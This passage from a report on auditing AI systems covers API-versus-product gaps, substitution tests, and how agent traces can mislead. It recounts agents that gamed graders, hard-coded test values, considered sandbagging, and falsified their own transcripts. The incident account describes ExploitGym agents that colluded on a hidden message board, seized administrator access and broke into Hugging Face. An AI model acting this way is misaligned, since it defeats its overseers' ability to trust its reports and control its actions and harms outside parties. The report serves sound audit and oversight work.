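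Some of the individual gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. The ranking of systems could also change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points on one reasoning benchmark through the API, but scored slightly below it on the website. A buyer who chose between two similar chatbots by their API scores could easily pick the one that performs worse on the website.

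The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. For the five systems whose system prompts had circulated publicly, adding those prompts to the API requests only reduced the average absolute gap from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference to accuracy. The companies don't disclose exactly which weights each website uses, so part of the gap may come from different models. Whatever the cause, an auditor who wants to know how the website behaves has to test the website.

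Testing a model through its API can make it look more or less harmful than it is in the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product showed more harmful behaviour than the API. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results if the direction of the error varies from model to model.

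### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

The first bug was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share. It peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server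 as the first.

The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an old workaround that seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the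 wrong setting affected.

Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints became more frequent. The causes were still hard to find because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

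An audit of the weights could not have found these bugs, because the faults were in the routing, a server setting and a compiler. An auditor who ran the weights on separate machines would have bypassed all three.

Testing through an API might not have helped either. Customers could also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's platforms, which the second and third bugs did not affect. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Even on Anthropic's own API, at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, an auditor would have needed about 375 separately routed requests for a 95 per cent chance of including a misrouted one. The auditor would then have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual.

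### A fault in the product but not the API

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again while the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identifies three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things.
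- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other prompt changes, this made the agent worse at coding.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. An auditor who tested the same models through the API in those weeks would have seen no sign of the trouble.

At first, Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems either, through their own use of the product or through their evaluations. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the forgetting bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version instead of the one for testing new features. The purchasing agent's maker could likewise have noticed the missing filter sooner if its own buyers had ordered through the live product.

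The new line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. An auditor who relied on the company's original tests would also have approved the change.

### Testing which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to models that others developed, such as Meta's Llama models. A customer who receives only text can't see whether the seller is running the advertised model or something cheaper. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe a statistical way to check. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

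To do this, the auditor needs a measure of distance between the samples. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let R be the average count for pairs within the trusted sample, S the average within the service's sample, and B the average for pairs with one answer from each. The distance is:

D = R + S − 2B

If both samples come from the same model, answers match across the samples about as often as within them, and D is close to 0. If the models differ, B tends to be lower and D rises.

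Some distance will arise by chance. To judge how much, the auditor can pool all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real samples did. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003, and the auditor has good evidence that the service's answers differ from the model's.

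In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied such a test to 31 endpoints, each a single Llama model served by one company, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for lower-precision and watermarked versions was 77.4 per cent, so a pass did not prove that a service was running the right model.

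A failed test does not prove fraud, since the company may have lowered the model's numerical precision, added a hidden watermark or misconfigured it. But some sellers do seem to substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but returned answers with the characteristic patterns of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

### What defeats the tests

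A dishonest seller can mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against Gao and colleagues' test. When a lower-precision copy of the model supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the seller only about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its lower-precision copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name is unreliable because the seller can put a false name in the system prompt. Token probabilities give much stronger evidence, but many sellers don't provide them, and the probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software.

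Honest sellers create another difficulty because they choose their own settings, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two older tests to tolerate ordinary differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a seller that substituted another model 10 per cent of the time.

The researchers' method uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. Unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. When a substitute model gave 10 per cent of the answers to 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest.

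In one setting, however, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method's detection rate never rose above 7 per cent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. In 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, the method also flagged a seller that openly added its own system prompt. An auditor needs the seller's documentation as well as its outputs to interpret such a result.

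Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model, because they lack the weights. An auditor with white-box access could run the weights and compare their answers with those from an ordinary customer account. For the purchasing agent, this would be one of the best uses of the access, since it would help connect findings about the weights to the product on sale. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar two-sample test to an agent's choice of tools, which could reveal a change of model even if the agent's emails looked the same.

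These tests would reveal the missing filter only if the auditor also sent orders that it should block.

### Keeping a finding up to date

The most direct remedy is to test the live product repeatedly. Gao and colleagues' test can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, without access to the weights. Kirgis and colleagues show how quickly results can go out of date. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as good behaviour through the API. In October, good behaviour was more common by a similar margin through the same endpoint. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both rounds, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing explains the reversal.

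For the purchasing agent, an auditor could place one fraudulent test order a day from an ordinary customer account. Provided the filter reliably blocks such orders when it is on, the auditor would find out within a day if someone switched it off. Subtler changes are harder to monitor. A daily statistical test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise three or four false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* also warns that in live use the correct answers may arrive late or not at all, so the auditor may have nothing to compare the system's outputs with.

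Companies could also tell auditors about changes. This works for deliberate changes, such as the lower reasoning default in Claude Code, which Anthropic explained to users in the product. But a company can't report a bug it hasn't found. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes of that summer's problems, according to its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

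Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They also propose automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the configuration, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. For example, a finding about the purchasing agent might hold only while a particular version of the filter screens every live order.

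The conditions are hard to choose. A finding might last only a few days if any edit to the system prompt cancelled it. If only "major" changes counted, the company might not have reported a line about keeping answers short, which is the kind of edit that made Claude Code worse. Somebody also has to check the conditions. The purchasing agent's maker could leave an expired finding on its website because nobody there knew the filter was off.

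Hardware can provide some of the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded into it. A customer can compare that record with the version the auditor examined, a check known as attestation. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small model on one chip, this protection reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once and by about 15 per cent when it handled one. But the seller has to adopt the technology, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller.

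Attestation identifies the software that ran, but doesn't show that the software works. A server with Anthropic's compiler fault could have passed the check, because it was running the code the company had deployed. The check also covers only what is inside the protected area. If the purchasing agent's filter ran on a separate server, the model's record would be the same whether the filter was on or off. To detect the difference, the attestation would have to cover the filter and the software that decides which orders go through it.

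## Auditing agents from their results, their records and their surroundings

An agent may take thousands of steps before it reports back, and its report describes only a few of them. Even when an auditor has confirmed that the agent under test is the one in use, the audit's findings still depend on which evidence the auditor examines. There are four main kinds:

- **The result** is what the agent delivers at the end, such as a report, a ranking or an order.
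- **The trace** is the record of one run.
- **System state** is the condition of the databases, mailboxes and other systems that the agent acted on, together with the logs those systems keep themselves.
- **The population** is the traces of many agents, or many runs, read together.

The purchasing agent's fourth fault, reporting checks it never made, looks different in its results, its records and its surroundings. Suppose its report states that it confirmed a bracket supplier's insurance. The report would read the same whether or not the agent had opened the insurer's register. The auditor could phone the insurer, but if 95 out of 100 suppliers are insured, an agent that reported all of them as insured without checking would still be right about 95.

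The trace is more informative. It contains the words "insurance confirmed" and a list of tool calls, none of which opens the register. This strongly suggests that the agent skipped the check, but the trace would look the same if the agent had opened the register and the call wasn't logged. The auditor can find out from the register's own log of who looked up which policy. If that log records every look-up and has no entry for this agent, the agent reported a check it didn't make.

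Looking up an insurance record doesn't change it, so an auditor needs the register's log to verify that the look-up happened. Actions such as placing an order or sending an email leave a record, so an auditor can often verify them from the contents of a database or mailbox.

An auditor can find some faults only by examining several copies of an agent together. Suppose copies that work for different customers share notes on suppliers. The first copy writes that a supplier's insurance "looks fine". The second reads this and writes "confirmed". The third finds two favourable notes and skips the check. In its trace, the third copy seems to be relying on a check that another copy made. The auditor has to follow the notes back through the other traces to learn that no copy opened the insurance register.

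### What scores hide

Most public tests of agents score only the result. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and kept the logs. To find out what the scores leave out, they had a language model search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour. Their most detailed analysis covered 1,634 traces from three benchmarks, which tested web research, scientific programming and the reproduction of published research.

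Some agents had not earned their scores. In eight cases, agents doing web research found the benchmark's own answers online. Others wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. Problems with the test also contributed to some failures. In roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

Very different failures can also get the same score. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so would one that leaked the user's credit card details while trying to answer. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. A company choosing between two agents with the same score would want to know which of them does this.

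Kapoor and colleagues also learned from the logs that one tested agent's prompt included examples from the benchmark, which gave the agent some of the material in advance. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they excluded the results.

They checked a sample of the flagged traces by hand to see how often the flags were correct. This check doesn't measure how many cases the language model missed, so the eight looked-up answers are best read as a minimum.

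Some risks leave no sign in the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, according to its reasoning text, considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. A model that had never considered underperforming would have produced the same answer.

Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors to decide what they are looking for before they search. If the concern is a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should miss as little as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because a person can easily check each one. Auditors also need the instructions the agent received, which can be hard to reconstruct because they may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider.

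### When the record is wrong

A trace can be inaccurate even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined the published records of one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent built for the test.

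The grader caused that gap because it ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. The grader assessed 98 per cent of the specialised agent's runs but only 51 per cent of the general-purpose agent's, and the software stored the rest as failures. When Liu replayed the agent's actions in the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30 to 43 per cent and the gap closed.

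Most of the improvement came from tasks that only required the agent to look things up. The benchmark passes any run on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so a pass doesn't show whether the agent did the look-up properly or did nothing. The insurer's register had the same problem. The result is more convincing for tasks that required a change to the database, where Liu found 23 runs that the leaderboard had recorded as failures even though the agent had made the required change.

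The traces also listed actions the agent had not taken. The grader runs a reference solution to work out the correct final state of the database, and the software added the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found such steps in 68 per cent of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the entire correct sequence. An auditor who relied on these records would credit the agent with work it had not done, although in this case the agent had made no false claim.

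Liu found the extra steps by comparing the records with lower-level logs of the agent's own calls. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but as of 3 November 2026 they had not corrected the archived records. These mistakes occurred in a project set up to make agent testing more rigorous, so auditors can reasonably expect similar ones in a company's private logs. They should find out which program wrote each log entry before treating it as evidence of what the agent did.

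### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can give a defensible verdict on what an agent did:

1. **Action recoverability.** The record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. "Opened the register" is not enough without the policy number and the reply.
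2. **Lifecycle coverage.** It includes the circumstances of each action, such as failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents.
3. **Policy checkability.** It contains the information needed to decide whether the agent followed a stated rule.
4. **Responsibility attribution.** It links the action to whoever or whatever was responsible, which may be a chain running from a user through several agents to an outside service.
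5. **Evidence integrity.** It has protection against unnoticed changes.

They illustrate the second condition with an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the rewritten one. Without those facts, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job or found a way around the policy.

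The third condition allows three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. Suppose a manager must approve each order before the purchasing agent places it, and the log lists approvals and orders without recording which came first. The auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule is undecidable if information it requires is missing from every relevant entry. Before reading any traces, an auditor can therefore compare the rules with the log's format to find which rules the log can't be used to check. The audit report should call compliance with those rules undecidable, because "no violations found" would mislead readers.

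For the fifth condition, Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection. At the lowest level, someone could change an entry without detection. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, a hash (a short code computed from an entry's contents) links each entry to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record without relying on the company's system. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is a weak reason to leave records unprotected.

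However, a signature shows only that an entry is unchanged since someone signed it, and the entry may have been false from the start. Signing the airline records would have preserved the grader's actions under the agent's name.

Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that a record may not show whether a missing step never happened or just wasn't logged. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. The register's log can show whether the missing insurance checks took place, because it doesn't depend on the agent's software.

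Evidence can also disappear before an auditor arrives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, such as the exact text in the model's context when it acted. They also recommend taking snapshots of document stores, because these keep changing. Outside facts can change too, as when a supplier's insurance lapses or is renewed after the agent claims to have checked it.

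### Access to the Hugging Face agents

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually useful for comparing these kinds of evidence because the investigators explained how their conclusions changed as they received more evidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

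Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. ExploitGym estimates that the task is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and this led to the attack.

The investigators were two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

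- which models were involved
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these and set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but two further invitations brought the total to six. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the research model either, because it had deactivated the model after the incident.

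The investigators had the full reasoning text of an unreleased model but lacked even black-box access to the model itself, a combination that doesn't fit the usual scale of access. They could read the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, but they couldn't rerun the same situation without other agents' messages to see whether those reasons explained what the agents did.

### What changed as the data widened

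The investigators received their evidence in stages, and their report includes a timeline of what they could conclude at each stage. They call traces "transcripts."

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | State of their conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing they could state with confidence |
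| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million entries | A map of the kinds of message, and a better grasp of how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million entries | A history of the agents' main joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered some transcripts |

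OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". This was a sensible way to find the break-in quickly, but it could easily have missed agents that organised the work or passed on information without breaking into anything.

The investigators estimated how much was missing from their transcripts by comparing them with the message board. They took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could match only three of those 15 to the agent that wrote them, while OpenAI matched six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

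The investigators checked the traces against the state of a system the agents had acted on, the board. Every message without a known writer pointed to a transcript the investigators didn't have. An auditor of the purchasing agent could do the same by taking 100 orders from the customer's accounts and looking for the run that placed each one.

On 3 August, before they knew the 30 per cent figure, the investigators had sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing sets because collecting everything would have taken much longer. By 12 August it had gathered a more complete set through a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. When the investigators repeated their test on the combined set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that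 produced them, and six more to an agent. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

Several conclusions changed as a result:

- **The role of "PHASEONE".** The investigators had taken this word for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It usually meant a particular agent, which had handed out much of the work.
- **The identity of the agents.** At first, they weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. With nearly all the transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer and establish that names were usually consistent.
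- **The extent of the coordination.** They could now follow joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents and put the main events in order.
- **The reliability of the transcripts.** They learned that some agents had altered what their own transcripts showed. An earlier search for deception had missed this, so the discovery owed something to better searching as well as to more data.

If the investigators had stopped after two days as planned, they could have reported little beyond a warning that their evidence was incomplete. They would also have misunderstood the role of the agent that organised much of the activity.

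### Why no single trace showed the coordination

A trace records what one agent read, wrote and did. It may show that the agent received an assignment, but not how many other agents received one or how they responded.

The agent PHASEONE sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might see an instruction from an intermediary and be unable to tell who had started the project.

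The first message from the agent that created the message board prompted many other agents to join. Yet when replies arrived, even that agent concluded in its reasoning text that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An auditor with only that transcript would have had good reason to make the same mistake.

Some behaviour is also hard to understand from a single transcript. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help other agents. Viewed alone, such a run could look like a clumsy agent that had crashed. The benefit appeared in other agents' transcripts, sometimes after the first run had ended.

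The first set of transcripts was so hard to interpret partly because an auditor needs both agents' traces to follow an exchange between them. A random 30 per cent of the traces would include both for only 9 per cent of exchanges (0.3 × 0.3), while 90 per cent would include both for 81 per cent. Three times as many traces would therefore give the auditor nine times as many complete exchanges. For a message that passes through three agents, the figures are about 3 and 73 per cent. OpenAI's first selection was not random, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But an auditor who wants to study coordination needs a much larger share of the traces than one who wants to know how a typical agent behaves.

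Using AI agents to read so many traces can introduce errors. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents doing the reading also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

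GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators never noticed it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. They also judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the scale of its use, seem secure because thousands of messages support them. Figures that depend on a language model's classification of each transcript, including the count of 700 agents in the attack, deserve more caution.

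### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified part of the record. Wijk and colleagues think the true share is somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some examples. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked. According to their reasoning text, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. They seldom reasoned about deceiving people. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity for other reasons.

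These alterations probably didn't affect the main findings, but they show that a trace can be inaccurate even if the company hands it over unedited. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, which doesn't rule out that an agent falsified them.

Signatures would not have solved the problem, because a false entry can receive a valid signature. Auditors need records that the agent can't influence. For the purchasing agent, the insurer's log is better evidence than a database belonging to the agent's maker, because the agent may be able to write to the database.

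Other parts of the same transcript can also help. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning text, and many used it to discuss tampering openly. An auditor who received only the tool calls, or a short summary of the reasoning, would have missed some of the best evidence that the tool calls were unreliable.

Agents could also have altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after they had gained wide access to the systems that held it. The investigators saw failed attempts to edit or delete messages and thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board much, but they couldn't rule it out. An earlier copy would have been stronger evidence, which supports Dehghantanha and Homayoun's advice to collect short-lived evidence first.

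### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report drew in part on the investigators' work, but they had not seen it or agreed to verify it. Where the two reports agree, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

They agree that impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

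The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked was a more important aim, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The second explanation better fits how much effort the agents put into tricking the scorer, although the agents gave varying reasons.

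The two reports also seem to disagree about the altered records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The statements may refer to different logs or different attempts, but neither report gives enough detail to be sure.

OpenAI could examine much more than the outside investigators. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is important evidence about where the behaviour came from, but the outside investigators could not check it because training was out of scope.

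OpenAI also had its own logs throughout, but it took a long time to recognise what they meant:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took it offline and replaced it, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
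- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.
- **19 July:** another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity with Hugging Face and informed the company. It made the connection public the next day.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, and nearly eight weeks after its staff first noticed a message board. It admits that the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It also says its current monitoring of reasoning text would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

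### What the agreed scope left out

The decision of 27 June to let the run continue was within the investigators' dates but outside their questions, which concerned the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues are open about such limits. Apart from the events in training from May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the agreement excluded:

- whether this was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
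- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, including whether filters it had switched off for the tests would have stopped the attack
- how far the security breach extended
- whether the agents used the board to attack unrelated targets
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate
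- whether the claims in OpenAI's reports were correct

More transcripts might have helped with a few of these, such as the search for other targets. The investigators would have needed the research model itself to find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances. To judge the safeguards and OpenAI's response, they would have needed the company's alerts and settings, and interviews with the staff who decided in June that the run could continue.

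## Internal and external audits

In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system, ideally staff who did not build it. In an external audit, outsiders examine it, with or without the auditee's cooperation. The labels indicate only whether the auditor works for the auditee. Readers tend to infer from them who paid for the audit, what the auditor saw and who could publish the findings, but any of these inferences may be wrong.

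*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* associates white-box access with internal teams, black-box access with outside researchers, and intermediate access with trusted third parties. Real audits often don't follow this pattern.

### Employer, payer, access and publication

Some companies hire an outside firm to do their internal auditing. The firm's accountants may read confidential records, report to the client's board and publish nothing. Accountants call this an internal audit because of its place in the client's organisation, although it is external by the definition above.

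*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that most third-party audits of algorithms come from organisations that are separate from the auditee but paid by it. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to go easy on the client. A regulator or an insurer could choose and pay the auditor instead, but Ghanem and Al-Bander find that auditors of this kind barely exist for AI agents.

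External auditors sometimes see a lot. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts, along with an internal review and one by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Internal auditors, however, may see very little. Gomez and colleagues list "structural" information, such as safety policies and organisation charts, as one option for what they could have. An employee with only that information would know less about how a model behaves than an outsider with a customer account. OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

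Auditors may also have access to evidence that they are not free to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A researcher with an ordinary account has no such confidential information to protect and can usually publish every prompt and answer.

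Publishing the evidence matters more in AI audits than in financial audits because the methods are less settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. People trust an accountant's signature partly because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books. Without such rules, other experts need to see the evidence before they can tell whether an auditor's judgement was sound.

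### The case for internal audits

By 2020, outside researchers and journalists had exposed many faults in AI products, but usually only after the products were in use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked at Google, argued in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies should look for such faults during development. They proposed an internal audit in five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
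2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building it and how, partly through interviews.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and help to decide what must change before launch.

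The strongest part of the argument for internal audits is that they can begin before launch. Once a product is live, a fault can be hard to trace, and repairing it may mean retraining the model. An internal auditor of the purchasing agent could have searched the training data for odd phrases before training began. When the engineer wanted to disable the safety filter, the auditor could also have asked who would turn it back on. An external auditor arriving a year later would depend on someone having recorded that decision.

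Internal auditors also know where to look, because they have heard which tests the developers found awkward and which team was rushed. They can follow up a suspicion the same day. But Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. The company also doesn't have to publish what they find.

Gomez and colleagues try to reduce that conflict of interest by adapting internal audit, which dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies. The auditors would report to the board. The chief audit executive, who leads them, would propose a plan focused on the largest risks, and the board would approve it. A product manager who disliked a finding would then have no power to suppress it.

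Companies could staff this function themselves, outsource it, or combine an internal head with outside specialists. An in-house team makes leaks less likely but raises more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the combination, because the internal head can control which specialists see the most sensitive material. They also want audit frequency to vary with the subject. Leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits.

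The proposal is plausible, but no trial has compared the faults such auditors catch with the faults others catch. Reporting to the board also helps less if the people who want a quick release control the board. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

Access also does not ensure that anyone looks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

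### The case for external audits

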